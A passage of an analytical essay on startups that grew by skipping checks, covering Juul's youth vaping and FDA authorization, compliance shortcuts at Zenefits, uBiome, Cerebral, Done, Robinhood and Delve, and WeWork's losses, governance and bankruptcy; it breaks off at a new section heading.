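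Juul also accounts for about four fifths of the decline, at least arithmetically. The share of all students who usually used Juul fell from about 12% in 2019 to about 0.2% in 2024, while total vaping fell from about 20% to 6%. These figures are consistent with the claim by JUUL Labs (2025) that underage use of its products has fallen by more than 98% since 2019. However, Juul use in 2024 was higher by a broader measure, since four times as many students had used a Juul in the past month as called it their usual brand.

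Some of those students switched to disposable e-cigarettes after Juul withdrew its sweet flavors in 2019 and the FDA began acting against flavored pods in 2020. The share of high school vapers using disposables rose from 2.4% to 26.5% in one year. Congress had raised the legal age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, and a few months later the pandemic kept students away from the classmates who supplied many of them. The new age limit and the pandemic may have reduced youth vaping more than Juul's decline did.

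### What the company knew

Evidence about Juul's earliest years comes mostly from lawsuits, which the company later paid roughly $3 billion to settle. Plaintiffs alleged that the board discussed marketing in January 2015, before the launch, including a plan to enlist the "cool crowd" through social media influencers and a partnership with Vice, which the company allegedly called the "#1 youth media magazine". Courthouse News' *Juul Cannot Duck Racketeering Claims in Sprawling E-Cig Suit* reports that they also accused directors of discussing whether to leave the nicotine content out of advertisements aimed at young people. If these claims are accurate, the board knew its marketing would reach a young audience. That audience could have been adults in their twenties, so the claims don't prove that the board wanted underage customers.

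By 2018 Juul almost certainly knew that young people were using its product. *Underage JUUL Use Patterns* cites a survey from around that time in which 8% of Americans aged 15 to 24 had used Juul in the past month. That November, Juul restricted sales of mango, fruit, crème brûlée and cucumber pods to its own website, which checked buyers' ages. It kept selling mint in shops, even though mango and mint had been high school students' two favorite flavors, according to *High school students’ use of JUUL pod flavors*. Vaping among high school students rose by another third the following year.

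Underage customers were also a substantial part of the business. *The youth e-cigarette epidemic* (Kaplan, Cherukupalli and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 31% of Juul users were aged 12 to 17, based on a national survey that ran from December 2016 to January 2018. A second survey gave 30%. These figures measure users rather than revenue, and teenagers who shared pods may have spent less than adult smokers. Still, the figures suggest that Juul would have grown noticeably more slowly if it had kept teenagers from using its product.

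Teenagers who became addicted to Juul kept buying pods, so the harm added to the company's sales. This makes Juul different from the invented example of the skipped safety check, in which an accident was an unwanted side effect of moving fast.

### Investors as managers

Plaintiffs suing Juul alleged that directors with a financial stake in the company had themselves pushed its growth among young people, whereas Benchmark said Uber's founder had hidden misconduct from it. The plaintiffs said that three directors, Nicholas Pritzker, Riaz Valani and Hoyoung Huh, had enough seats to control the board and knew that the marketing appealed to young people and that youth sales were growing. North Carolina sued the same three directors and Juul's two founders in 2021.

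The directors said they had done only ordinary board work. In April 2021 a federal judge, William Orrick, let racketeering claims against them proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. Orrick relied partly on an allegation that the directors had chosen the content and slogan of "Make the Switch", a later campaign for adult smokers. He acknowledged that this allegation might not relate directly to marketing to young people, but thought it plausibly showed that the board directed the company's marketing.

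In another ruling, quoted by Courthouse News, Orrick described the directors' alleged "ultimate aim" as cashing in on their shares by preparing the company for an investment from Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes. If the allegation is true, the directors resemble the fund in the invented example that sells before the harm comes to light.

In December 2018, Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, according to *$12.8 Billion Minority Investment by Altria in JUUL* (2018) by the company's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb. Altria's shares carried no votes until antitrust regulators cleared the deal, after which it could appoint a third of the board. Altria also agreed to give Juul access to its infrastructure and services.

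Altria's purchase price valued Juul at $38 billion, up from about $16 billion in a private funding round that July, according to Profit's *Marlboro owner Altria buys a third of vape company Juul* (2018). The announcement came two days after the Surgeon General issued an advisory on the youth vaping epidemic, so Altria knew about the problem and was still willing to pay more than twice the July valuation. It may have expected Juul to keep growing among adults, or thought that regulators would not do much. The plaintiffs alleged that Altria had joined a scheme to keep mint pods on the market. By March 2023, Altria no longer owned any of Juul.

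Venture funding only partly explains the rise in youth vaping. Cigarette companies depended on young customers long before venture capital existed, and the FDA notes that almost 90% of adults who smoke daily began by age 18. Juul's biggest investment also came from a cigarette company, after Juul already dominated the market. Private money probably helped Juul reach more teenagers sooner, but any nicotine company profits when people start young, whoever owns it.

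### The FDA changes its mind

To authorize a new tobacco product, the FDA must find it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The company has to show that the benefits, mainly to adults who switch from cigarettes, outweigh the risks, including that young people will start using it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Juul applies for authorization |
| June 23, 2022 | The FDA denies the applications and orders Juul's products off the market |
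| June 24, 2022 | A federal appeals court temporarily blocks the order |
| July 5, 2022 | The FDA suspends its denial to review the science further |
| June 6, 2024 | The FDA withdraws the denial and returns the applications to review |
| July 17, 2025 | The FDA authorizes the device and its tobacco and menthol pods |

In its 2022 denial, the FDA said Juul's data on possible genetic damage and on chemicals leaching from the pods were insufficient and sometimes contradictory. The denial did not rest on youth vaping. Filter's *Juul Ordered Off the US Vape Market by the FDA* reported that the agency had seen no clinical sign of an immediate hazard. The denial still nearly bankrupted the company. When the FDA withdrew it two years later, the agency cited new court decisions about other manufacturers and its review of Juul's information.

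Juul's case for authorization in 2025 depended heavily on two studies it had sponsored. In an online randomized trial, 17.9% of smokers who used the tobacco-flavored product reported a year later that they had not smoked in the past 30 days. The other study followed adults for two years after they bought Juul. Between 38% and 47% of those using tobacco pods and between 44% and 52% of those using menthol had switched completely from cigarettes, depending on how the analysts treated people who dropped out.

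The FDA compared the second study's results with success rates of 5% to 6% for smokers who try to quit unaided and 8% to 9% for those using nicotine patches or similar products. That comparison probably makes Juul look more effective than it is, because people who buy an e-cigarette may be unusually keen to stop smoking. The trial's 17.9% is a more cautious estimate, but still about twice the rate for nicotine replacement.

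The agency was more skeptical of Juul's claim that its products could prevent between 875,000 and 1.25 million early deaths by 2100. That calculation assumed Juul would hold 35% to 50% of the market for most of the century, but its share had fallen to 17.8% by 2024.

Menthol was the harder decision because the FDA accepted that menthol e-cigarettes pose a "known and substantial risk to youth". The agency required evidence that menthol helped more smokers switch than tobacco flavor did, and the two-year study suggested that about five or six more of every 100 users switched with menthol. The study did not show this advantage among people who had smoked menthol cigarettes, the group one would most expect to want menthol pods.

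### The critics' objections

Eight senators objected in a letter published by the Office of Senator Durbin (2025). They asked how the FDA could authorize menthol pods after the agency had written that only device access restrictions, such as a fingerprint lock, could sufficiently reduce the risk of flavored products to young people. Juul had not proposed any. According to the FDA's review, a lock could have lowered the amount of adult benefit Juul had to prove, but the company could still win authorization without one by proving a larger benefit. The senators have a stronger argument on whether five or six extra switchers per 100 users is enough.

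They also asked whether the agency had considered Juul's past marketing and pointed out that a former health adviser to President Trump now led the company's federal lobbying. That connection is a reason to look closely at the decision, but it doesn't show that anyone influenced it.

Stanton Glantz, a longtime tobacco researcher, complained that most of the research the FDA cited was from before 2020 (Glantz (2025), in *FDA ignores current science to give Juul a pass*). His objection has some merit for health effects, which researchers have studied a great deal since then, but less for youth use, where the agency relied on the 2024 survey.

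In August 2026 the FDA also authorized Juul2, a newer device that an adult can lock with a phone app. Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026) notes that the lock is optional. If the adult never turns it on, a teenager can still use the device. A competing device, the Glas G2, won't work away from its owner's phone and makes random biometric checks.

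### What authorization says about the earlier years

The FDA's decision supports Juul's claim that its device can help smokers. The company's stated purpose was therefore more than a cover story, which is an important difference from Theranos.

But in 2025 the agency was judging tobacco and menthol pods, under marketing restrictions, when 3.2% of young vapers called Juul their usual brand. It did not authorize the mango, mint or crème brûlée pods that Juul sold during its rapid growth, and it found the research inconclusive on whether flavored e-cigarettes help more smokers switch. The device had changed little since 2019, but the same test might have gone very differently then, when more than a quarter of high school students vaped and most of them used Juul.

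The FDA also has to judge whether a product will do more good than harm from now on, which is separate from whether its maker behaved responsibly. Juul could have started with tobacco flavor, advertised only to smokers and expanded once it had evidence about who was buying. That would have slowed its growth, and a competitor with sweeter flavors might have taken the market first.

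## Compliance shortcuts in insurance, health and finance startups

Juul sold e-cigarettes for years before they needed a regulator's approval. Startups that arrange health insurance, prescriptions or stock trading have less freedom, because the law already requires a qualified person to check much of what they do. These checks are often the slowest part of the business. Software can sign up a thousand customers almost as easily as ten, but each insurance seller needs a license and each doctor can see only so many patients in a day. Ambitious growth targets therefore put these companies under pressure to take shortcuts with the checks.

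| Company | The slow check | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Zenefits | Employees must train for and obtain a license before selling insurance | Let unlicensed employees sell, and faked training hours |
| uBiome | A doctor must decide that a patient needs a test | Allegedly misled the doctors who approved its tests |
| Cerebral and Done | A clinician must examine a patient before prescribing stimulants | Pushed and paid clinicians to prescribe |
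| Robinhood | A brokerage must check that options trading suits a customer | Let software approve customers with little human oversight |

The evidence is strongest for Cerebral, because it admitted the facts, and for Done, because a jury convicted its executives. Zenefits and Robinhood settled without admitting or denying what regulators found. The account of uBiome comes from charges against its founders.

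### Zenefits and the 52-hour course

Zenefits, founded in San Francisco in January 2013, gave small businesses free software for managing their staff. More than 90% of its revenue came from the commissions it earned when those businesses chose it as their health insurance broker. By mid-2015 it had almost 1,500 employees. Anyone who sold insurance needed a license in every state where they had customers.

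California required applicants for an insurance license to study for 52 hours in an approved course, certify under penalty of perjury that they had done so, and pass an exam. The online course used a timer. The SEC (2017) found that in June 2013 Parker Conrad, the co-founder and chief executive of Zenefits, gave some employees a small program he had written that kept the timer running when nobody was at the computer. Employees called it the "macro". About 100 of them received instructions for it over the next two years, and managers helped repair it when it broke.

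The macro helped employees fake compliance with the course's required hours. It did not answer the course's quizzes, and its users still had to pass the exam. Conrad himself had studied for more than 52 hours, using other materials. Someone could reasonably argue that the exam is what matters and the hours are a formality, but a company that thinks a rule is pointless can campaign against it, as Uber did with limits on taxis.

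Skipping the training also saved very little time. If all 100 employees skipped the whole course, they saved 5,200 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work by one person. California later fined Zenefits $7 million, including $4 million for getting around the training rules, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance commissioner's enforcement action against Zenefits results in multi-million dollar penalty* (2016). The $4 million comes to about $770 for each hour saved, although the state suspended half of the total fine.

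The unlicensed selling was a bigger problem. After an employee passed the exam, the state could take weeks or months to run a background check and issue the license, and some employees spoke to customers in the meantime. By early 2014 Zenefits was seeking customers in all 50 states, but it did not require employees to get out-of-state licenses until January 2015, even though these usually took only an application. Zenefits estimated that employees who may have lacked the right license sold nearly 2,000 of its roughly 8,000 California policies in 2014 and 2015. Regulators penalized it for the missing licenses rather than for selling bad policies, so it is unclear how much this harmed customers.

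Rival brokers complained about Zenefits, and Washington state opened an investigation in March 2015. Two months later the company raised about $500 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. One investor sensibly asked how many employees had lacked licenses but, as at Theranos, the answer came from the company. Zenefits replied that it was "above 90% compliance" and that past violations might bring penalties of $5,000 to $10,000. At least 40 state regulators eventually imposed penalties totaling more than $11 million, about a third of it suspended. Even if Zenefits had meant $10,000 per state, the total for 40 states would have been $400,000.

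In November 2015 Zenefits learned that a news story was coming and told regulators nationwide about its licensing problems. Its lawyer's email to Alaska that month mentioned the expected press attention, according to the Alaska Division of Insurance's *Stipulated Agreement and Order*. Conrad resigned in February 2016. Fortune's *More Trouble For Zenefits Over Unlicensed Insurance Sales* (2017) reported that New York fined the company $1.2 million. The SEC then fined it $450,000 for misleading investors and made Conrad pay about $534,000. According to Axios (2017), this was the SEC's first such action against a technology "unicorn", a private company worth more than $1 billion.

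Conrad lost far more in a private settlement with investors. It gave them a larger share of the company, at a new valuation of about $2 billion, and cut the value of his stake by about $67 million. The SEC alleged only negligence by Conrad and Zenefits, not deliberate fraud.

Conrad shared the macro five months after Zenefits was founded and before any of its large funding rounds, so pressure from investors in those rounds can't have been the original cause. But venture money paid for the rapid hiring that later overwhelmed the company's licensing system.

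### uBiome's doctors and insurers

uBiome, another San Francisco startup, first sold a kit that compared the bacteria in a customer's gut with those of other customers. It cost less than $100. The company later added clinical tests and sought as much as $3,000 for them from health insurers, as Becker's Hospital Review's *UBiome co-founders charged in $60M fraud* recounts. Health insurers generally pay only for tests that are medically necessary, so this much larger source of revenue depended on doctors deciding that patients needed them.

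Prosecutors said that many of uBiome's tests were neither clinically validated nor medically necessary. They accused the founders, Zachary Apte and Jessica Richman, of deceiving the clinicians who approved tests and, according to Clinical OMICs, of falsifying documents when insurers asked questions. The founders also allegedly misled investors about the company's reliance on a "captive" group of doctors (Fox Business' *San Francisco startup uBiome sees founders charged with fraud*). If that is true, doctors still approved the tests but lacked most of the independence that made their approval useful.

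Higher bills to insurers helped the company look like a growing medical business. A 2018 funding round valued it at nearly $600 million. According to Constantine Cannon's *Catch of the Week*, the authorities alleged that the founders hid important information from the company's board and its top lawyer. If so, the investors were victims, though their willingness to pay for fast growth may still have tempted the founders.

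The scheme allegedly ran from late 2015 to early 2019. uBiome suspended its clinical business in 2019 after an FBI raid and filed for bankruptcy that September. A grand jury indicted both founders in March 2021. By mid-September 2026, they had agreed to pay $125,000 each to settle the SEC's case, according to Law360's *Fecal Testing Startup Founders Reach $250K Deal With SEC*. Prosecutors had said the two sold investors more than $12 million of their own shares, according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *uBiome Co-Founders Charged With Federal Securities, Health Care Fraud Conspiracies*. The two settlement payments total about 2% of that amount.

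### Cerebral's prescription targets

Stimulants such as Adderall are a standard treatment for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but they can be addictive, and American law tightly controls them. Relaxed rules on online care let clinicians prescribe them without meeting the patient in person. Cerebral and Done relied on these rules to sell monthly subscriptions for online treatment.

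Cerebral raised hundreds of millions of dollars during the coronavirus pandemic, Healthcare Dive reported. In an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), it admitted setting targets for how often its clinicians prescribed drugs. The chief executive believed that patients who got a prescription were more likely to keep paying. In January 2021, about 95% of first visits by patients on a medication plan ended in a prescription. The share fell to 91% in March, and the chief executive called getting back to 95% the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY".

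No medical research supported that number, and the calculation did not account for whether a patient's condition called for a drug. Cerebral's chief medical officer, who was partly responsible for meeting the target, told colleagues there were good reasons to end a first visit without a prescription, such as a patient wanting time to think or seeking drugs to misuse. Cerebral nevertheless told supervisors to speak to clinicians who left more than 20% of their new patients without a prescription, and to discipline them when appropriate. From January 2022 it offered supervisors bonuses for raising the prescription rate.

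Many clinicians did not go along with this. Some complained that the target looked like "pill pushing", and managers partly backed off. The rate fell to about 83% by December 2021 and did not recover. Only two supervisors received bonuses, of $1,500 each. Licensed clinicians were a fairly effective check here, even though most were contractors whom Cerebral paid $35 to $45 a visit.

In October 2021 Cerebral found that ADHD patients were about 5% to 8% more likely to stay if they received a controlled drug instead of another ADHD medicine. It then aimed to prescribe stimulants to nearly all patients diagnosed with ADHD and no other condition, up from 52.7%. The target had some medical justification, because stimulants are generally the first treatment for most adults with ADHD alone. But some clinicians doubted that all of these patients had ADHD, and a target of nearly 100% left them little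 room to act on that doubt.

Over about three months, Cerebral emailed more than 500 clinicians about more than 1,700 patients' records, asking them to consider changing the treatment or correcting the diagnosis code. Managers calculated that, of 800 patients flagged in one month, 240 received drugs they would not otherwise have had. That figure is probably too high, since it seems to count every clinician who acted on an email, including any who only corrected a code. It still shows that managers thought the emails were getting more patients onto medication.

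Cerebral's payments also favored prescribing controlled drugs. Clinicians must check a database of a patient's past prescriptions before prescribing these drugs, and Cerebral paid them $10 for each check, but only for ADHD patients. Nurses who filled in for absent clinicians got $25 for each controlled prescription and $10 for any other. The company was also slow to deal with more than 2,000 suspected duplicate patient accounts. At least one patient used duplicate accounts to get stimulants from several clinicians after Cerebral had flagged that patient for misusing stimulants.

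In March 2022, as journalists investigated Cerebral, some of its leaders warned the chief executive that a "growth at all costs" mentality threatened the company's survival. They wrote that clinical quality and ethics "are not factored into decisions". Cerebral fired the chief executive that May and entirely stopped prescribing controlled drugs in October. It later forfeited $3.65 million. Prosecutors added a fine of $2.92 million but deferred it because the company could not pay, and they plan to waive it in 2027 unless its finances improve.

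### Done and the 30-second refill

Done Global, a California company founded by Ruthia He, took compliance shortcuts much further. Its executives wanted a valuation of more than $1 billion and spent over $40 million on social media advertising, according to the DEA's *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2026). Done limited first appointments to half the usual length and pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD. Patients could then get refills automatically without seeing anyone.

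Some clinicians signed a prescription every 30 seconds, and Done paid them up to $60,000 a month. The executives wanted to avoid appointments because they limit how many prescriptions a clinician can sign. A clinician can see four patients an hour in 15-minute follow-ups, the shortest that Cerebral offered, but can approve 120 refills an hour at 30 seconds each. David Brody, Done's clinical president, prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 people without evaluating them or looking at their records.

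Done's customers and their families bore much of the harm. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn the company to stop prescribing to their children. Some clinicians authorized refills for patients who were being held in psychiatric hospitals against their will, and even for patients who had died.

Pharmacists were a second check because they can refuse to fill a prescription. After news reports in 2022 raised questions about Done, large pharmacy chains began blocking its prescriptions, and Ruthia He set up another company to get around them. Done also falsely told insurers that it used urine drug tests and had already tried other medicines, and insurers paid about $12.3 million for the drugs. Cerebral's clinicians had been able to slow their company by refusing, but Done fired or would not hire clinicians who refused to take part.

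When federal investigators asked for documents, Ruthia He deleted files and moved staff to encrypted messaging. In November 2025, a jury convicted her and fellow executive Brody of distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted her of conspiring to obstruct justice. In July 2026, Judge Charles Breyer sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined them $1 million each (Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done sentenced to six years in prison*).

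The two companies took similar shortcuts at about the same time under the same relaxed rules, which suggests that competition and weak regulation mattered as well as funding. Prosecutors also described Done's executives as trying to attract investors, not yielding to existing ones. The hope of a billion-dollar valuation can apparently distort a company's decisions before it raises much venture money.

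### Robinhood's approval bots

Robinhood's app lets people trade shares and options without commission. An option is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price. Some options strategies can lose more money than the customer put in, so a brokerage has to look into a customer's circumstances before approving options trading.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages, found that Robinhood relied mostly on software it called "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options. The bots often accepted answers that were inconsistent or made no sense. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who failed its own criteria or showed other warning signs. Its managers did too little to check what the bots were approving. Automation was not necessarily the mistake, since a well-designed program could apply the criteria more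 consistently than a hurried employee.

FINRA also penalized Robinhood for failures that had little to do with a licensed check. On March 2 and 3, 2020, its website and app shut down while markets were moving sharply, and some customers lost tens of thousands of dollars. Robinhood did not use its emergency plan because it covered only events at the company's physical location. Customers also had trouble reaching support, according to the *Consent Order Robinhood Financial LLC* (2023), a settlement with state regulators. These failures more closely resemble Uber's thin safety margins in Tempe.

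Robinhood gave millions of customers false or misleading information, including wrong account balances. One customer who had turned off borrowing in his account took his own life in June 2020. Robinhood had shown him an inaccurate negative balance, and he left a note saying he did not understand how he could have used borrowed money. FINRA did not say that the inaccurate balance caused his death.

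Robinhood failed to report tens of thousands of complaints that might have alerted FINRA earlier, mainly because its policy wrongly exempted whole categories of them. In June 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to then, fining Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $12.6 million. FINRA's head of enforcement said companies could not sacrifice compliance for a willingness to "'break things' and fix them later". But FINRA did not identify a growth target like Cerebral's, so the link between Robinhood's growth and its weak checks is an inference.

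### Which companies could repair themselves

Zenefits made the most thorough repairs. It replaced Conrad and the head of sales, hired a chief compliance officer, and required everyone who sold insurance to complete 52 hours of further education. Staff had earlier used software to get around the rules. Zenefits now changed its sales software so that employees could not close a sale without the right license, which slowed sales very little.

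California suspended half of its fine partly because Zenefits had reported itself. That was generous, since the state was already investigating and a news story was about to appear. A spokesperson told Fortune (2016) that Zenefits had a "clean bill of health" from its main regulator, but the company still had to pass an examination in 2018 to avoid paying the suspended half.

Zenefits survived, but in September 2017 it announced that it would stop acting as a broker, Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Zenefits, Co-Founder to Pay $1M for Misleading Investors* (2017) reported. Brokerage had been its main source of revenue. The cost of obeying the licensing rules may have contributed to that decision, but other brokers obey the same rules and stay in business.

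Cerebral also hired compliance staff and replaced its chief executive, but it gave the job to its chief medical officer, who had been responsible for both prescription targets. Someone who knew the problems that well may have been able to fix them quickly, but the change of leadership looks less complete than the one at Zenefits.

A company's chance of recovery probably depends on whether its business still works once it restores the check it skipped. Zenefits could get its employees licensed, and Cerebral could treat patients without controlled drugs. uBiome would have lost most of its insurance revenue if its tests were unnecessary, and Done was selling easy access to stimulants. But Done's founder also obstructed investigators, and uBiome's founders allegedly lied to insurers, so dishonesty may explain those two outcomes just as well. Five companies are too few to tell the two explanations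 apart.

### Startups that sell compliance

Delve, a startup valued by investors at $300 million, used AI to help other young companies show that they met standards for data security and privacy. Its backers included Y Combinator, a well-known program that funds and trains new startups. Delve's customers need compliance certificates to win contracts, so a slow audit can hold up their sales, and Delve promoted itself as the fastest option.

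In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of producing identical audit reports, making up evidence of security controls, and sending the work to unaccredited firms overseas, according to Inc. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported the writer's allegation that Delve was fast because it was "skipping major framework requirements". Several customers announced they were moving to competitors, and Y Combinator removed Delve from its program.

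The founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, denied the accusations and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. Delve also said the reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates. Templates could explain identical wording but not invented evidence, if there was any. The departures show that some customers and an investor were worried, which is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a regulator's findings.

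If the accusations are true, the damage could spread further than it did at Zenefits. One unreliable certifier can mislead many companies about their own security, along with the customers who rely on their certificates. A cautious buyer could ask the auditor named on a certificate what it tested, much as Theranos's investors could have called Pfizer.

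## WeWork and investors who pushed for faster growth

WeWork raised more private money than any of the compliance startups and gave its founder more votes than Uber gave Travis Kalanick. But it rented out desks and offices, so when it failed, the losses fell mostly on investors, landlords and employees. WeWork is therefore a useful contrast with the companies whose growth endangered customers or the public.

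Adam Neumann and Miguel McKelvey founded WeWork in New York in 2010. In August 2019 its parent, The We Company, published a prospectus, the document investors receive before a company lists its shares. Private investors had last valued the business at $47 billion. Within six weeks the company had postponed the listing and Neumann had resigned as chief executive.

### Long leases and short memberships

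WeWork leased office space, divided and furnished it, and sold memberships to freelancers and companies. Its law firms, Skadden (2019) and Cravath, told the SEC that its American leases averaged about 15 years, while its membership agreements averaged less than two years. Fitting out a space took four to six months, and it took about three more months to fill it enough to earn meaningful revenue.

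This can be a sound business, because many customers will pay extra for the freedom to leave. In a recession, though, members can leave while WeWork still owes the rent. By mid-2019 it had committed to pay landlords $33.9 billion under leases it could not cancel, while its members had committed to pay it about $4 billion, according to Bisnow. The two figures cover very different lengths of time, so the immediate gap was smaller than it looks. WeWork was also attracting more large companies, which held 40% of its memberships, up from 30% a year earlier.

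The accounts in WeWork's prospectus show revenue and losses growing together:

| Year | Revenue | Net loss | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $436 million | $430 million | $1.91 |
| 2017 | $886 million | $933 million | $2.05 |
| 2018 | $1,822 million | $1,927 million | $1.93 |

Outside investors in WeWork's subsidiaries bore some of the 2018 loss, which is why newspapers usually reported it as $1.6 billion.

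The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that WeWork said it could one day make a profit if it "stopped investing in our growth" and let its existing offices mature. The company's accounts only partly support this. In 2018 it spent about $1.2 billion on opening offices, marketing and developing new markets, but without that spending it would still have had an operating loss of about $480 million. Many offices were new and partly empty, so the loss would probably have shrunk as they filled, though it is hard to say by how much.

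### SoftBank's money

SoftBank, which also bought a large stake in Uber, began investing heavily in WeWork in 2017. CTech's *WeWork's Prospectus* puts SoftBank's total investment at $10.6 billion. Fortune put everything WeWork had raised at $8.4 billion, so the two totals evidently count different things. SoftBank's $2 billion investment in January 2019 gave WeWork its $47 billion valuation, according to Fortune's *What WeWork's IPO Prospectus Tells Us About Its Business* (2019).

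That number was always somewhat inflated. A startup's headline valuation applies the price of its newest shares to all its shares, even though the newest ones usually come with extra protections, such as a liquidation preference.

SoftBank's influence on how fast WeWork expanded is harder to document than its spending. According to a 2017 Forbes profile, Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, told Neumann and McKelvey that they were not crazy enough. He was clearly encouraging them to be bolder, but the remark doesn't show that SoftBank set particular targets or overruled anyone who wanted to slow down.

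The accounts also suggest that WeWork was already spending recklessly before SoftBank invested. In 2016 it spent almost two dollars for every dollar it earned, and that ratio barely changed afterward. SoftBank's money let WeWork keep spending this way as it grew, and the company's annual loss more than quadrupled in two years.

Gleason, Kannan and Rauch argue in *Fraud in startups* (2022) that founders and venture investors both want very fast growth before they sell, so the investors have little reason to restrain the founder. The people who buy in last bear the cost. WeWork fits this fairly well. Benchmark, the firm that helped force out Uber's chief executive, had a partner on WeWork's board from July 2012, long before SoftBank bought in at much higher prices. If WeWork's stock market listing had succeeded, new shareholders would have taken on some of SoftBank's risk.

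Gleason and colleagues also call WeWork a case of fraud, which is harder to accept because its prospectus disclosed the losses and Neumann's dealings with the company. WeWork's presentation of profit was open to criticism, but that is very different from inventing revenue, as Theranos did.

### Neumann's votes and side deals

Neumann's super-voting shares carried 20 votes each, while the shares offered to the public carried one. According to CTech, he owned about 113.5 million super-voting shares and SoftBank owned 113.9 million ordinary shares. That gave Neumann about 20 times as many votes as SoftBank.

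The We Company warned in its prospectus that Neumann would control a majority of the votes and could choose and remove the directors. He would lose this control only if the super-voting shares held by him and certain people he transferred shares to made up less than 5% of the company's stock. His control also exempted WeWork from the usual requirement that independent directors decide pay and board nominations. Securities law experts told Reuters that WeWork was asking investors to accept weaker governance than other technology startups had (DiNapoli, 2019, *Founder's grip on WeWork may be hard for investors to stomach*).

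Neumann also did business with the company he ran:

- WeWork rented space in buildings that he partly owned. It owed at least $237 million in future payments under these leases, according to CFA Institute's *Nine Cursory Observations about WeWork* (2019).
- WeWork lent him $7 million in 2016 at 0.64% interest, which he repaid.
- In April 2019 it lent him $362.1 million at 2.89% interest so that he could buy WeWork shares early under his stock options. He settled the loan that August by giving the shares back.
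- A company he controlled received $5.9 million of partnership interests in exchange for rights to the trademark "We".

The Real Deal's *WeWork's IPO filing sheds light on a startup posting massive losses* (2019) calculated that Neumann had received almost $1 billion in loans and credit from WeWork and its lenders. That figure makes his dealings with the company look larger than they were, because the biggest loan paid for WeWork's own shares and a $500 million credit line came from banks. WeWork's rent on his buildings was less than 1% of its lease commitments.

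These deals showed that WeWork's board was not restraining its founder, though they didn't cause the company's losses. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert quoted in Bloomberg Law's *WeWork Gave Founder Loans as It Paid Him Rent, IPO Filing Shows* (2019), asked why any investor would trust such an arrangement. When the SEC asked for a single chart of all the transactions, WeWork refused, arguing that a summary would leave out important context.

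### Profit without the full costs

WeWork had already invented a measure of profit called "community adjusted EBITDA". Its prospectus used a similar one called contribution margin, which subtracted the costs of running its offices from membership revenue but excluded many other costs, such as headquarters and marketing. By one version of this measure, WeWork made $142 million in the first half of 2019. Under standard accounting rules, it lost $904 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Flags Cash-Flow Measure That Made WeWork Look Profitable* (2019).

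Another version of WeWork's profit measure also changed how the company counted rent. Accounting rules require a company to spread the cost of a lease evenly over its whole term. If an office costs $1 million a year for 15 years, with the first nine months free, the total is $14.25 million, or $950,000 a year. But WeWork would pay only $250,000 in cash in the first year. This version used the lower cash figure, which made new offices look much more profitable.

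The SEC wrote on August 30 that contribution margin "could be misleading" and asked WeWork to remove it. WeWork's lawyers replied that free rent made little difference. In the first half of 2019, the cash version of the margin was 26% at its newer offices and 24% at its mature offices, which no longer had free rent. This was a reasonable answer about free rent. But the great majority of WeWork's leases were in the first half of their terms, and rents typically rose later, so even most of its mature offices had not reached their most expensive years.

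WeWork offered to drop the cash version. On September 11 the SEC asked for a clearer name and presentation rather than repeating its demand for removal. Business Insider reported that contribution margin stayed in the prospectus until WeWork canceled the offering.

The SEC also questioned an illustration that assumed members would fill every desk. It called WeWork's desk count "unduly aspirational" because the count included 724,000 desks in places WeWork had not yet leased. WeWork removed the illustration and revised the desk count.

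### The failed listing

WeWork published its prospectus on August 14, 2019. About three weeks later, it was reportedly considering cutting its valuation by more than half (Fortune, 2019). By then it had reversed the trademark deal.

Turner and Tan (2019) reported in *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann to Get Its IPO Back* that on September 13 WeWork cut Neumann's votes from 20 to 10 per share and promised that none of his relatives would sit on the board. Even after the cut, he would still have had about ten times as many votes as SoftBank.

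The company postponed the listing on September 17, when its proposed valuation had fallen to about $10 billion, according to IB Interview Questions' *WeWork's $47 Billion IPO Collapse in Six Weeks*. Neumann resigned on September 24 under pressure from the board and SoftBank. WeWork formally withdrew the listing on September 30.

Neumann had enough votes to resist his directors, but he could not replace the money WeWork had been counting on. Banks had agreed to lend the company up to $6 billion only if its listing raised at least $3 billion, so without the listing it lost access to both sums. In October SoftBank agreed to a $9.5 billion rescue that would give it about 80% of the company.

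The press reported that Neumann's exit package was worth up to $1.7 billion, including a $185 million consulting fee and the right to sell SoftBank almost $1 billion of shares. SoftBank later backed out of the share purchase, and Neumann sued. He settled in 2021 for considerably less than the original package.

### A second listing and bankruptcy

WeWork went public in October 2021 by merging with BowX, a listed shell company. SoftBank's investment vehicles held about 70% of the shares, according to the prospectus WeWork filed that year. The pandemic had emptied many offices by then, but WeWork still had to pay for its long leases.

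WeWork filed for bankruptcy protection in New Jersey on November 6, 2023. In the petition, included in its *Affidavit of Trish Barrett* (2023), the company estimated the group's liabilities at between $10 billion and $50 billion. It also listed hundreds of related companies, many named after a single address. Putting each lease in its own company can limit what a landlord can claim from the rest of the group.

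WeWork (2024) announced in April that it had agreed on new terms with four more landlords, subject to court approval. The reorganization canceled or changed hundreds of leases. An affiliate of Yardi Systems, a property software company, took 60% of the business, and SoftBank's affiliates kept 20%, according to a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki.

### The phone booths

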